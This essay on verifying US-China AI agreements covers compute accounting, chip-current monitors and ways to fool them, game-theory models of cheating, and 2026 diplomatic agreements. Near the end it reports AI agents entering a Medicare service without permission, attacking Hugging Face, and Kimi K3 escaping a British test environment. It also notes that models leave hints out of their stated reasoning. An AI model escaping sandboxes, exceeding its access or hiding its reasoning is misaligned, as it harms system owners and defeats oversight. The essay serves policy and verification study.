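| Chips | 10,000 | Count them and check serial numbers | 12,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Top speed | 10¹⁵ a second | Compare them with known chips and examine the code | 2 × 10¹⁵ a second | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation | 40% | Estimate it from similar runs and measurements of power | 50% | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
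| Time | 100 days | Read electricity meters | 110 days | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so a 10 per cent error in any one of them changes the total by 10 per cent, and small errors in several inputs can compound. If the company really had 10,500 chips, ran them for 110 days and achieved 50 per cent utilisation, the total would be 5.0 × 10²⁵. The real run would then break a limit of 4 × 10²⁵, even though the declared total was below it.

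Inspectors with access to the building could fairly easily confirm the number of chips and how long they ran. The chips' top speed is harder to confirm, because many AI chips calculate about twice as fast when engineers use less precise numbers. An inspector who knows the chip model also needs to know what kind of arithmetic it was doing.

Utilisation is the hardest input to confirm. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and how much depends on the engineers' skill. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors estimate how many hours of chip time the declared training should have needed. The company's chips ran for 24 million hours. If inspectors believe that competent engineers would achieve 50 per cent utilisation, they would calculate that the training needed only 19.2 million. The remaining 4.8 million hours equal 2,000 chips running for the full 100 days. The company may have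 used them to train a secret model, or its engineers may have been less efficient than the inspectors assumed. Treating the gap as a violation could therefore punish an honest company, while ignoring it could let a dishonest one use a fifth of its data centre in secret.

Electricity use gives only a rough measure of how much computation chips have done, because the energy a chip needs for one operation varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip's age. Baker and colleagues note that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. Chips also repeat some calculations to avoid storing the results, so they may do more operations than the training requires. Governments could probably enforce a limit on computation much sooner if the danger arises only when a company exceeds it several-fold than if a 20 per cent excess matters.

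### The trials of 2026

Researchers have begun to infer what a chip is doing from external measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe to record the electric current in a single advanced AI chip, an Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, software could tell training apart from running a finished model and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead used the chip's own readings, which is cheaper because it needs no extra sensors, but the chip's owner could falsify them.

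Both of these methods learn what training looks like, whereas the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a record of permitted work and raises an alarm at anything that doesn't match. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work on one H200 GPU, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

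That is impressive for one chip, but 10,000 chips at the same false-alarm rate would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could investigate only a few, so they would need a way to combine the alarms. Kimpson also found that the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore need some control over the data centre when they make the recording. The trial used a small model, and nobody tried to defeat the monitor by studying how it worked.

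Other projects are at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would hash all the data entering or leaving a data centre, so that a company could not easily get the results of a secret project out through the network. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilots. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system to repeat and check calculations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies have an interest in the success of the technology they develop, so Lucid's use of outside attackers is especially valuable.

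### Which claims can be checked, and when

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They think useful monitoring devices outside the chips could be ready in as little as several months. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that chips that meter their own use, and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, did not yet exist at "governance grade".

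| Claim | Now | After several years of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| A declared site has about 10,000 chips | Yes, if inspectors can visit | Yes, with continuous monitoring |
| A published model passes an agreed test | Yes, anyone can run the test | Yes |
| An unpublished model passes an agreed test | Only if the developer gives access | Probably, in a jointly guarded data centre |
| A declared run stayed within a compute limit | Roughly, with the developer's help | Probably, with a margin of error |
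| A developer used only the data it declared | No | Probably for most of the data |
| There is no hidden data centre | Partly, through intelligence | More reliably, if inspectors track chips from the factory |
| An army is not secretly using AI in its weapons | No | No |
| A model has no harmful intentions | No | No |

Random checks might confirm 90 per cent of a model's training data but could easily miss a few documents about viruses, which could be enough to make the model dangerous.

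Rivals cannot check each other for secret military use, for both technical and political reasons. The methods for data centres are designed to detect thousands of chips working for months, whereas a drone may need only one small chip to recognise a ship. A navy could also copy a legally trained model onto its drones without using much compute. Inspectors would need access to the weapons to check this, and Kahl thinks both sides would regard such access as an invitation to spy. Harack and colleagues therefore expect checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

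A model's intentions are a different problem, because even its developer may not know them. A model that passes a test may behave differently elsewhere. A model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence either, as Anthropic found when its models left out the hints that had changed their answers. Inspectors could confirm that a developer ran every test in the agreement and that the model passed, but not that the tests were good enough.

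### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

One way to find hidden chips would be to check their location remotely. A server at a known place could send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. American lawmakers from both parties have proposed a bill, the Chip Security Act, to require location checks of some kind on exported AI chips, mainly to catch smugglers.

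On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company made for Chinese customers within the limits of American export controls. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator mentioned the lawmakers' demands and said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia told reporters that its chips had no backdoors, according to Fortune (2025).

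Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building such features at all. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that he cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. The US government promoted this encryption chip in the 1990s, and it had a built-in way for officials to read encrypted messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip, and the project failed.

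A chip can support location checks without having a kill switch, but a Chinese customer has no good way to confirm that it doesn't have one. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Pakistani officials had a similar worry about American equipment for their nuclear warheads. American inspectors would be just as suspicious of a Huawei chip that reported on its own activities. Beijing also had little reason to help with location checks, which were mainly meant to enforce export controls it had never accepted.

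The dispute is a strong argument against relying on features that one country builds into the other's chips, but it is less relevant to checks that both countries have agreed to and can examine.

### Designing the checks together

Baker and colleagues would put the monitoring in separate devices, such as power sensors and network taps that copy the data passing between machines. Both countries would use the same simple designs, which anyone could read. Each would watch the other make the devices and would take apart a random sample. The devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so they are much easier to inspect than an AI chip.

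If the two countries work together, an engineer on either side could sabotage the work by leaving in a flaw that hides their own country's training. Bucknall and colleagues propose open development as a remedy. But an open design gives a cheat more time to study it, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details secret. The two countries might, for example, publish the design of the sensor but not when inspectors will visit.

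Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a processor that both sides must trust. Their device would send its hashes to the inspectors as light, and a simple optical splitter would send an identical copy to the company. The company could then confirm that the inspectors were receiving only hashes, but could not use the splitter to change what they received. Both sides would still have to ensure that no other cable leaves the building.

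If such devices worked, they could also change the argument about chip controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States might sell more chips abroad if it could verify how customers used them. Beijing might then have its own reason to accept monitoring, though many Americans who want a longer lead over China would still oppose the sales.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a similar disagreement about measurement. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it for years, partly because some American officials believed that Moscow was exceeding the limit. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded far away. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a legal Soviet test could look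 too large to Americans who judged it by tests in Nevada.

Scientists made the first contact. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site. The governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. That August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

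The Americans preferred to measure an explosion with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how large the explosion was. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which did not require foreigners to work so close to a bomb. The experiment let both sides compare the two methods on the same explosions. It gave them measurements that neither could easily dismiss, though it did not make them trust each other. In 1990 they signed new rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty finally came into force.

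### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet government rejected the proposal as spying. In 1992, after the Cold War had ended, NATO countries and former members of the Soviet bloc signed the Open Skies Treaty, and regular flights began ten years later.

Its rules made it hard for either side to cheat or to learn too much. The cameras could not show details smaller than about 30 centimetres, which was enough to identify a tank but not to study its equipment. The host country could inspect the aircraft and cameras before a flight and put its own people on board. It also received a copy of the photographs, so it knew what the visitors had seen. Cankaya and colleagues' optical splitter would do much the same for a data centre.

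The Open Skies Treaty produced good measurements, but the United States and Russia both left it when relations worsened. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over some areas and withdrew in November 2020, and Russia withdrew the following year.

### How AI differs from a nuclear test

Seismometers can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, even if the host country wants to hide it. A training run produces no such signal, so inspectors depend much more on the host's cooperation. They also have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, because the same chips can be used to train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

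Unlike a limit set in kilotons, a limit on compute gradually loses its force because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Governments would have to keep revising it. A finished model is also a file that someone can copy, and measuring the training run correctly would not show where the copies went. The companies that own the leading models also have trade secrets to protect, both from each other and from foreign inspectors.

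These differences make AI agreements harder to check, but joint experiments are no less useful. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks. Its authors include Jeffrey Ding and the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. Amodo also names the 1988 experiment as an inspiration.

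An AI version could start with each country training a harmless model in one of its own data centres and letting engineers from the other estimate the compute before it revealed the true figure. Both would learn how large their estimation errors were without exposing a frontier model. American and Chinese engineers would have to agree on the sensors and examine each other's designs, which Hawley's bill would probably make illegal.

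## Why a shared standard holds or collapses under competition

A government may decide that cheating is worthwhile even if it expects inspectors to notice. Economists study such decisions with repeated games, in which two players face the same choice many times and can react to each other's earlier choices.

In the following illustrative game, two countries decide each year whether to keep a shared safety standard that slows down their AI developers. The numbers are invented and show how much each country values each outcome.

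| | B keeps the standard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the standard** | 3 each | 0 for A, 5 for B |
| **A drops it** | 5 for A, 0 for B | 1 each |

If the countries played only once, each would do better by dropping the standard, whatever the other did. It would get 5 instead of 3 if the other kept the standard, and 1 instead of 0 if the other dropped it. Both would therefore drop it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

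When the game repeats every year, a country that breaches the standard can lose the other's cooperation in later years. Let q be the chance that a country notices the other's breach in a given year, and assume that a country that notices a breach drops the standard for good. Each country also weights next year's results by δ relative to this year's. If δ is 0.8, getting 1 next year is worth 0.8 now. The weight is low if a government is impatient or doubts that the game will last another year.

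A country that cheats for a year gains 2. With probability q, it then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Keeping the standard pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, so δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

| Chance of noticing a breach each year (q) | Lowest weight at which keeping the standard pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |

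Better monitoring lets less patient governments cooperate, but q cannot exceed 1, so no amount of monitoring helps when the weight they put on next year is below 0.5. The weight can easily fall that low in a race that may end soon. If two governments value next year at 90 per cent of this one, but see an even chance that somebody will have won by then, their weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each will then cheat even if the other is certain to notice.

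A decisive win also makes cheating more rewarding. If dropping the standard alone were worth 20 instead of 5, a country would gain 17 by cheating, and even perfect monitoring would deter it only if the country's weight were about 0.9 or more. The agreement collapses if both countries know which year will be the last. Neither can punish cheating after that year, so both will cheat in it, which leaves no reason to hold back the year before, and so on back to the present.

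More frequent checks can help by letting each country react sooner if the other cheats. A race with an even chance of ending within a year has only about a 6 per cent chance of ending in any one month, so a country that cheats has more to lose if its rival reacts within a month. But monthly checks fail if a month of cheating is enough to win.

The game also leaves out false alarms. If measurement errors had a 5 per cent chance of ending the agreement each year, it would probably collapse within 14 years even if nobody cheated. Governments could forgive the first alarm, but that would reduce the expected penalty for cheating.

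### How decisive and how dangerous the race is

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on agreements enforced through AI chips, compares the expected value of keeping an agreement with that of cheating. It sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and of a disaster at 0. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 2, losing it is worth 0, and the chance of disaster if a side cheats is 20 per cent. If slow detection gives the first side to cheat a 90 per cent chance of winning when there is no disaster, cheating is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44, which is more than keeping the agreement. If fast detection cuts that 90 per cent to 50 per cent, cheating is worth only 0.8. Even with fast detection, cheating is worth more than keeping the agreement if winning is worth more than 2.5.

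It is unclear whether winning would be worth that much. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that even very advanced AI would let a country safely destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, a country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. So leaders who wrongly expect a decisive win may still abandon an agreement.

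The danger of a disaster can make cheating less attractive, because it threatens the country that cheats as well. In the invented game, if dropping the standard alone carries a more than 40 per cent risk of losing everything, the expected payoff from cheating falls below 5 × 0.6 = 3. Neither country then wants to be the only one to cheat. But a country that keeps the standard alone still gets 0, so each will drop it if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. In this situation, the countries need reassurance more than the threat of punishment.

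Some writers think the AI race is closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how harmful a race must be to a state before pausing is in that state's own interest. An agreement requires both governments to consider the harm high, and they may disagree about it.

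In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and they can settle into keeping pace with safety research. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

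In the middle range of risk, restraint depends on how quickly each firm learns what the other is doing. If safety research moves at half of AI's top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed. If detection takes long enough, this lead is worth more than continued restraint. Restraint can survive even long delays in detection when the risk is high enough, but monitoring cannot preserve it when the risk is low.

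This is a fairly strong argument for contact that reveals unreleased work, such as placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei wants. The same model also supports cooperation on safety research, because the faster that research moves, the less firms give up by keeping pace with it.

### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In their model, teams compete once to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster for everyone.

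A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. With an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
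| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A strong team that knows only its own capability expects to win, so it can be careful. If it also knows that its rival is almost as strong, it cuts safety to stay ahead. In the second row, where enmity and μ are both low, teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. Lower enmity makes the weaker team less eager to overtake, so the stronger one can take more care.

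Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended this model by adding luck. A number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If two equally capable states compete and one cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning is:

1/(1 + e^(−0.1m))

That is 52 per cent if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and almost 100 per cent if m is very large. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners when they learn they are close. When m is low, they gain little by cutting corners, so openness is safer on balance than each state knowing only its own capability. In one simulation with high enmity, openness becomes the more dangerous option when m rises above 6.

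The historical cases include the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. When Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of this. But when the Soviet Union showed how far it had come by launching Sputnik, the first satellite, the United States sped up its own space programme. The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they also differed in other ways.

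In the two older models the race happens once, so states cannot use what they learn to enforce a promise. That is why these results seem to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's advice to reveal more. If two countries have an agreement, knowing what the other is doing lets each respond to a breach, but without one they may learn only how close the race is.

Open models already make some of this knowledge public in the United States and China. Research contacts could add information about unreleased models. That information would help enforce a limit, but sharing it is risky if both governments believe a small lead would be decisive. Exchanges about how to test a model carry much less of this risk.

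Faster detection can also backfire when there is an agreement to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing AI cannot start again, and it is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make cooperation harder, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Both may then keep racing. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes attractive again, because the rival will soon notice and follow. If trust is very low, both race no matter how good the monitoring is.

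A behavioural experiment gives some evidence that people react to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. How safely they acted depended on their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind, not only on their appetite for risk. Governments have advisers and more time to think, but they may fear falling behind even more.

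### When a safety advance encourages racing

Imbrie and Kania worried that safer military AI would lead a rival to use it sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this problem. In the model, two states gradually learn to build a weapon. At any time, each can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version brings a better chance of winning but also a higher risk of a disaster that harms both.

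In one example, enmity is fairly low, one state is ahead, and each use of the weaker version by a state that could build a stronger one carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. When the most powerful version carries a 21 per cent risk, both states can hold back at first and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Such a race ends in disaster about 4 per cent of the time. If researchers cut the 21 per cent risk to 16 per cent, both states use the most powerful version at every stage, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Further safety improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already using the most powerful version and can't switch to a riskier one.

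The result reverses if enmity is so high that both states would use the powerful weapon anyway. A safety advance then makes the weapon less dangerous without changing either state's plans. Stafford and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider withholding an advance until it is large, or to work on making a weaker system safer so that states prefer it. For military AI, the model supports Imbrie and Kania's worry only if commanders are holding a weapon back because it is unreliable.

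They also found that a state slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, it may gamble on a version it barely understands. A state that catches up can compete more safely, and one that falls far behind may give up. This complicates Anthropic's case for a longer American lead. A lead so large that China gave up might reduce the risk, but a smaller one could make Chinese developers more reckless.

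*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that uses research ties to prevent such a gamble. The laggard gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside enforcer because each side wants to keep what it gets from the other. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the laggard is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind. This is one of the better theoretical arguments for keeping research ties, because a country that has already cut them cannot offer to continue them as a reward.

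### Standards that enforce themselves

Some standards need no punishment because a country that breaks them alone only hurts itself. If Chinese and American ships use the same distress frequency, each can hear the other's calls, and a country that changes its own frequency loses this and gains nothing. With a standard like this, a country that dropped it alone in the invented game would score less than 3 instead of 5. Neither country would be tempted, even if it were impatient or knew that the other would never notice.

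*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, similarly treats setting standards as a coordination problem, adopting safe practices as a stag hunt, and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma.

Cospas-Sarsat, a satellite system that finds ships and aircraft in distress, shows how rivals can keep a self-enforcing standard. US law required some distress beacons from 1972, and by 1975 there were more than 250,000, according to *A little history*, published by the French space agency CNES. The United States, Canada and France were working on satellites to locate beacons, and the Soviet merchant marine ministry was considering its own. Both projects planned to use 406 MHz, a frequency the International Telecommunication Union had reserved for distress beacons.

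Agencies from the four countries signed a memorandum in 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December and relations worsened, but a trial of the Cospas-Sarsat satellite distress system still began in September 1982. The system became operational in 1985, and the four countries signed a lasting agreement on 1 July 1988, according to Microwave Journal's *Architecture of the Cospas-Sarsat Global Satellite Distress and Safety System*.

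Cospas-Sarsat's anniversary bulletin attributes the project's appeal partly to its humanitarian purpose and to having "no exchange of funds and no technology transfer". A Soviet satellite could pick up an American yacht's beacon without either country knowing how the other built its equipment. If Moscow had moved its beacons to another frequency, American satellites could no longer have helped find Soviet ships, and Moscow would have gained no military advantage. eoPortal's *COSPAS-SARSAT* reports that the programme had 45 member countries by October 2023. More than three million beacons now use it, so a member would lose much more by leaving than it would have in 1985.

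Even here, only the common signal is self-enforcing. A country could use the beacons and leave others to launch the costly satellites. Countries can also quarrel over whose signal to adopt, though in this case an international body had already reserved the frequency. Cospas-Sarsat is therefore a good precedent for a common AI reporting format, but a poor one for a limit on AI development because no member had to give up a military capability.

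Most proposed AI standards can be sorted by asking what a country would gain if it broke them alone.

| Proposed standard | Gain from breaking it alone | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions of AI terms | None, since others may misunderstand its messages | Enforces itself |
| A common form for incident reports | None, since its reports become harder to use | Enforces itself |
| Reporting every serious incident | It can hide a weakness or a secret project | Tempts cheating |
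| Testing every frontier model before release | It can release models sooner | Tempts cheating |
| Human approval before a weapon fires in peacetime | Its weapons can react faster | Tempts cheating |
| A limit on compute | It can build a more capable model | Tempts cheating |

An incident channel combines the two classes. Both governments want the line to work and the messages to be clear, but neither may want to admit that an AI agent has escaped from a military laboratory. Agreeing on a reporting form is therefore much easier than getting honest reports. A government that fears accidents in its own country is less tempted to release untested models, so it may require some tests whatever its rival does.

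Governments can make a costly standard more attractive by rewarding those who keep it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see too many secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Companies that complied could sell to governments at better prices and keep access to valuable markets.

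In the invented game, market access could help sustain the standard. If other countries notice half of all breaches and a government caught cheating loses 3 in sales that year, a government that drops the standard alone gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average. Cheating is still the better choice for a single year, but the weight needed to prevent it falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The two governments that saw an even chance of the race ending within a year had a weight of 0.45, so even they would keep the standard.

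Offering market access in return for keeping safety standards works only if a cheater has sales to lose and does not expect a decisive win to make up for them. Hawley's bill would close the American market to Chinese AI regardless of the safety standards Chinese companies kept, so Washington could no longer offer them access as a reward.

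## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and which standards they already share

All the public agreements on AI between the American and Chinese governments would fit on a single page. They carry no penalties for breaking them and no rewards for keeping them. The two countries' domestic rules, which they wrote separately, have more in common, but they overlap much more in vocabulary than in tests.

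### From Geneva to Beijing

Both countries first joined statements with other governments. In November 2023 they signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American-led resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly. But China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit that year, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

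American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first talks devoted to AI. The American delegation included Tarun Chhabra, who later defended chip controls before a Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. The two sides published separate accounts and held no second round before President Biden left office.

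Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima that November, affirming the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was unusual because Beijing had long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear forces. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that a few years earlier, defence officials in each capital had strongly suspected the other side of using AI in or close to nuclear launch decisions. He credits unofficial dialogues with keeping the subject under discussion while formal contact had stopped.

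Patricia Kim, another contributor, describes the statement as a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the leaders promised less than that. If an early-warning program reported that missiles would land in ten minutes, a president would still make the decision, but with little to go on except that report. Kim cautions that carrying out and verifying the pledge will matter far more than rhetoric. Neither government has publicly explained how it would show the other that it was complying.

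Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, Lim and Kok reported. Chinese diplomats still treated the meeting as a commitment. In July a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was ready to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

### The September agreements

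The AI dialogue finally began as part of trade talks. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of the economy, in New York. Bessent then announced the dialogue and said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), although officials had met in Geneva two years before.

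After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published lists of what they had agreed. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews printed the AI passages from both lists in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House text | Chinese government text |
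|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The US and Chinese governments gave different impressions of whether they had agreed on a name for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and replaced it with "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. But the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own text, and a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects" the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to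 use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

This could matter in a dispute, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. An American official who did not want to report an escaped coding agent could argue that it was nowhere near superintelligent. That would be a poor argument, since the White House evidently means AI in general, but a shared definition would rule it out. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary is meant to settle such ambiguities.

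The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### Shenzhen and the military promise

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of the promise from the same interview. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions that SI makes". But he then ruled out autonomous AI only for "major military actions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

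Suppose a patrol drone over the South China Sea has to decide whether to fire on an aircraft. The promise applies if it covers any military decision, but may not if it covers only major operations, because one drone firing one missile is a small action. That missile could still start a war, so the narrower promise might leave out the accident both countries have most reason to fear. Colin Kahl's proposed pledge on peacetime encounters would cover it directly.

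Beijing does not appear to have confirmed the military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control" and guard against its safety risks. The account also covers Taiwan, drugs and online fraud, but does not mention military decisions. Bessent may still be right, because governments often leave things out of such accounts. But American officials can hold Xi to a public promise much more easily than to Bessent's description of a private one.

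A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The phrase "a human being involved" could mean that an officer approves each shot or only starts the system in the morning.

Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. The two sides kept competing. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two governments left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. It is unclear whether they held the AI exchange planned for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

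### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, so it is a good test of whether their agreements can work in practice. They have not said publicly what either side must report, and the official texts mention only "incidents". In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. By November he was describing a way to report any serious incident involving a country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

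Three cases from 2026 show how much the definition matters. None was an attack on or by China, but each could have been if the agent had reached a different computer.

| Case | What happened | Would it be reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, June | It entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise | Probably not as a threat to national security, but perhaps as a serious incident |
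| OpenAI agents, July | About 700 of them attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face | Probably as a serious incident, and arguably as a threat to national security |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | It broke out of a British government testing environment | Unclear, because British testers were running a Chinese model |

OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had accessed records tied to individual patients or clients in the Medicare case. Under a strict threshold, the United States would have had nothing to report even if the database had been Chinese. But Chinese officials who found an American AI model inside a government health system would take it seriously. A threshold based on damage is also hard to apply because nobody knows the extent of the damage in the first few hours. It might be better to require a notice whenever an agent enters the other country's systems without permission,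 whatever it does there.

China may have had a stake in the Hugging Face attack even though the target was not Chinese. Chinese companies publish their models on the site, and an attacker who controlled it could in principle replace their files with altered ones. But if each country had to report every attack that might indirectly affect the other, they would send a great many notices.

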